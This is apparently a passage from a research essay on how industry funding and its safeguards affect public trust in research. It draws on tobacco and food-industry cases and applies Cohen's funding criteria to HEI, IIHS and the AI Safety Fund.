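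A second experiment, with 1,076 people, tested combinations of safeguards. One safeguard was better than none, but two or three were no better than one. A partnership between Purdue and Kellogg's scored 4.45 without safeguards and at most 5.20 with them. Partnerships between Purdue and the campaign group scored at least 5.51 whatever their safeguards.

Besley and colleagues recruited people through an online marketplace for small paid tasks, so their samples don't represent the whole public. Even so, their results suggest that a body shouldn't choose its safeguards by how much they impress people. HEI's separate review committee may prevent errors that an arm's-length agreement wouldn't, even if the public gives HEI no extra credit for it.

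### The right to review a paper

Barrios and colleagues surveyed economists and a representative sample of 1,500 US adults. They described a paper's findings, asked respondents how much they believed them, and then disclosed a possible conflict of interest. Disclosure reduced trust in the findings by 28% on average.

Control over data strongly affected trust. Trust fell by 52% if a company had supplied private data and kept the right to review the paper, but rose by 12% if it had waived that right. The exact percentages depend on how the researchers converted verbal answers into numbers. For example, they counted "somewhat" less trust as a 20% fall. But the gap between the two conditions is too large to be explained by the conversion method.

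The amount of money mattered less. A $10,000 consulting fee reduced trust by 37%, while a $1 million fee reduced it by 44%. Small grants may therefore do little to reassure readers if the funder can still check the results before publication.

Undisclosed conflicts can also harm researchers who have none. Suppose readers would value an independent paper at 100 and a conflicted one at 61, and believe that 35% of papers are conflicted. If they can't tell which is which, they will value every paper at about 86. When they learn that a paper is conflicted, they will value it about 29% less, close to the average in the survey. Independent researchers lose 14 points because of other people's conflicts, which gives them a good reason to prove their independence.

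Disclosure alone is a poor way to judge independence. Only 2% of the economists in one survey believed that their colleagues disclosed conflicts properly. At the National Academies workshop in 2022, Sunita Sah of Cornell University explained that to discount a paper correctly, readers would need to know how much a conflict had biased it. Some ignore the disclosure and others discount too much. Busy readers may take disclosure as a sign of expertise and trust the author more. The tobacco researcher Stanton Glantz complained in *National Academies of Science Engineering and Medicine publishes informative report* (2023) that the workshop report lacked guidance for regulators and the public on how to allow for industry bias.

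### Trust in AI research

AI safety researchers start with less public trust than most scientists. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,716 US adults in February 2025, who rated AI scientists' trustworthiness at 2.97 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.56 for scientists in general. The gap in perceived competence was smaller (3.65 against 3.91). The survey asked whether people supported federal funding for AI research, but not how company funding affected their trust, so it doesn't show that company money caused the lower trust.

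Other recent work is also only indirectly relevant. *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, by Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho, is about trust in the companies themselves. In ANU Reporter's *Big funding, big doubts* (2024), Kimin Eom of the Australian National University said that learning about scientists' financial motives reduced trust in science. Eom suggested that universities and governments should fund and manage research together with industry. This might improve the research, but the experiments with Kellogg's give little reason to expect a government partner to restore public trust.

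It is hard to find an experiment that gives people the same AI safety study and varies only who paid for it. Someone could run one quite cheaply by naming a developer as the funder in one version, the AI Safety Fund (AISF) in another, and a government in a third. The experiment should also vary whether the developer could review the paper, because AI developers often control the models that researchers need, much as companies control private data.

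### Criteria for judging a research body

Specialists can look past a funder's name. The best-known list of criteria comes from Cohen, Zeller and colleagues, in *Criteria for evaluating tobacco control research funding programs*, published in 2009. It grew out of a workshop whose 30 participants ranged from scientists who took tobacco money to people who thought nobody should. Outsiders can check most of the eight criteria from documents:

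- Selection is transparent and independent. The body should publish its deadlines, scoring rules and reviewers' names, and no reviewer should work for the industry.
- Researchers compete for the money. Open calls and the number of applications are good evidence of this.
- Researchers own their data and can publish freely. The grant agreement should make this clear.
- The industry does not set the research agenda. Checking this requires a record of what funders suggested and what the body did about it.
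- An independent board runs the body. The bylaws should show who appoints and removes its members.
- Rules protect against conflicts of interest. A written policy is not enough if the board can waive it, as van der Eijk and colleagues found at the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World.
- The industry gains little publicity that could damage public health. Advertisements, annual reports and court testimony show how companies use the research.
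- The arrangement is feasible. This depends on whether anyone has done it before and whether it needs a new law.

Cohen and colleagues applied these criteria to four ways of funding research with tobacco money. A levy and court-ordered payments did best on independence but were hard to achieve. Grants paid directly to universities were the easiest to arrange and the least acceptable. Voluntary payments through an independent body came in between, with HEI as the example of how such a body could work. One of the colleagues, Robert O'Keefe, worked at HEI. This doesn't make the example wrong, but it means HEI's favorable assessment came partly from someone who worked there.

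They also recommended that prestigious outsiders review each body, perhaps every five years, and publish a report. GAO's 1986 review of HEI was similar, but Congress had to request it.

### Where the experts disagree

Outsiders disagree most sharply about how the research agenda should be set. Cohen and colleagues want it set independently of anyone with a stake in the outcome, yet they praise HEI, whose funders comment on its plan. They seem to accept the funders' comments because HEI's research committee makes the final decision. Lisa Bero's stricter standard leaves less room for such comments, because it requires independent people to control the whole research cycle.

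Rita Redberg, a cardiologist at the University of California, San Francisco, told the National Academies workshop that she checks individual studies for signs that the sponsor chose the trial sites, helped to analyse the data, or reviewed the paper before publication. In one case, a researcher had to withdraw a paper at the last minute because the sponsor had the right to approve it. The paper, which showed that a generic thyroid drug was equivalent to the branded version, eventually came out. These checks help readers, but they can't reveal a study that nobody commissioned.

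Experts also disagree about publicity. Sah suggested that companies could advertise how much they give to independent research, while Cohen lists such publicity as a danger. Sah's approach gives companies a reason to contribute even when they don't control the work. They may need one, because companies withdrew from both of the attempts to pool their money at institutions where Bero had worked. For tobacco companies, though, a reputation for supporting science was part of the harm.

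Cost is another obstacle. Redberg pointed to a 2005 rule at the medical journal JAMA that required an independent statistical analysis when a sponsor had been involved in analysing the data. In *Building consensus on interactions between population health researchers and the food industry*, some researchers rejected a principle about independent statisticians because they couldn't afford the extra staff.

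### Applying the criteria

The table applies the first seven of Cohen's criteria to four arrangements: HEI, IIHS, the AISF under the Meridian Institute, and the AISF after the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) took it over. It leaves out feasibility because all four have existed. "Unclear" means the public documents described so far don't settle the point.

| Criterion | HEI | IIHS | AISF under Meridian | AISF under the FMF |
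|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent selection | Yes | No, staff choose | Partly, companies' role unclear | Unclear who chose |
| Competition for money | Yes | No, in-house research | Second round only | Inherited an open call |
| Freedom to publish | Yes | Publishes ratings, formal rights unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Independent agenda | Partly, funders comment | Partly, insurers oversee staff | Unclear, company advice planned | Unclear who sets topics |
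| Independent board | Mostly, funders approve members | No, nearly all insurers | Separate from the companies | No, company representatives |
| Conflict-of-interest rules | Yes | Unclear | For applicants, unclear for reviewers | Unclear |
| Little publicity for funders | Partly, takes no policy positions | No, members can brand its videos | No, fund helped meet a White House pledge | No, same pledge |

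HEI does best, and its main weakness is the research agenda. IIHS does badly, but the criteria exaggerate the problem because Cohen and colleagues wrote them for companies that fund research on their own products. IIHS's funders are insurers, who usually benefit when its findings lead to safer cars, and their publicity does little harm if it encourages people to buy those cars. Anyone using such a list should first ask which results the funders would like.

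The AISF clearly lost one protection when the FMF took over, because company representatives now govern the organisation that manages the fund. Cohen and colleagues also say that an intermediary's existence must not depend solely on the industry. Meridian met this condition because it had other clients. HEI meets it as long as the EPA keeps paying, but the FMF depends on its members' fees.

Most of what outsiders would need to know about the AISF is still unclear. *PMI-funded foundation for a smoke-free world* (2024) met the same difficulty when it revisited the 2009 criteria after the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World broke with Philip Morris International. A thorough assessment was impossible because the foundation had not announced critical details about its governance and decisions. An unclear entry isn't evidence of bias, and the FMF may have good rules that it hasn't published.

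Even a row of "yes" entries would not prove that a body is independent. The Council for Tobacco Research could have earned several for its ordinary grants while company lawyers helped choose its special projects.

### The case for refusing industry money

Some researchers think no set of safeguards is good enough. In 2004, two posters at a meeting of the International Society for the Prevention of Tobacco Induced Diseases acknowledged funding from Philip Morris. The society's executive committee expressed regret and endorsed a position statement titled *There is No Scope for Tobacco Funded Research in our Society* (Hedley, 2004).

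There are good arguments for refusing industry money. Researchers may feel obliged to a funder, or hope for another grant, even when the money has no conditions. Companies can use a respected scientist's name whatever the scientist finds. Freedom to publish doesn't prevent industrial selection, in which companies fund researchers whose methods already tend to produce favorable results. If safeguards restore only part of the public's trust, a university may decide that the money isn't worth the damage to its reputation.

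Refusing money also requires careful rules. Cancer Research UK, a charity that funds much of Britain's health research, agreed a protocol on tobacco money with the universities' association. But *Conflicted and confused* found that universities' policies often left important questions open. A promise not to accept tobacco companies' research money doesn't settle whether a university can take a grant from a foundation the companies fund, or a donation for scholarships.

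The usual objection to refusing industry money is that important research would go undone. Besley and colleagues argue that society would lose a significant amount of sound work if scientists turned all of it down. Public funders don't always fill the gap. Cohen and colleagues note that tobacco caused almost 30% of US cancer deaths, but tobacco research received only 2.3% of the National Cancer Institute's 2003 budget. Thomas Eissenberg, one of Cohen's co-authors, has also argued that tobacco companies should pay to evaluate their products, because otherwise the public is subsidising the companies.

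If outsiders refuse company funding, companies may do the research themselves and keep it private. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe how Exxon produced accurate predictions of global warming in the late 1970s but did not disclose them. Scientists at technology companies generally sign non-disclosure agreements and need permission to publish. An outside grantee with a firm right to publish would at least have a chance of making such findings public.

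This reply is weaker than it looks, because companies can bury their own research whether or not they also fund outsiders. Refusing voluntary grants also doesn't rule out industry money. A government can impose a levy, which Cohen and colleagues rate highly on independence, and *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* favours industry payments that someone independent administers.

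The case for refusing industry money is strongest for an industry like tobacco, which has a long record of deception and can be taxed to pay for research. Refusal is harder to justify where no levy exists and outsiders know little about a new hazard. In AI, it would also solve only part of the problem, because a scientist who turns down a developer's money may still need that developer's permission to study its most powerful model.
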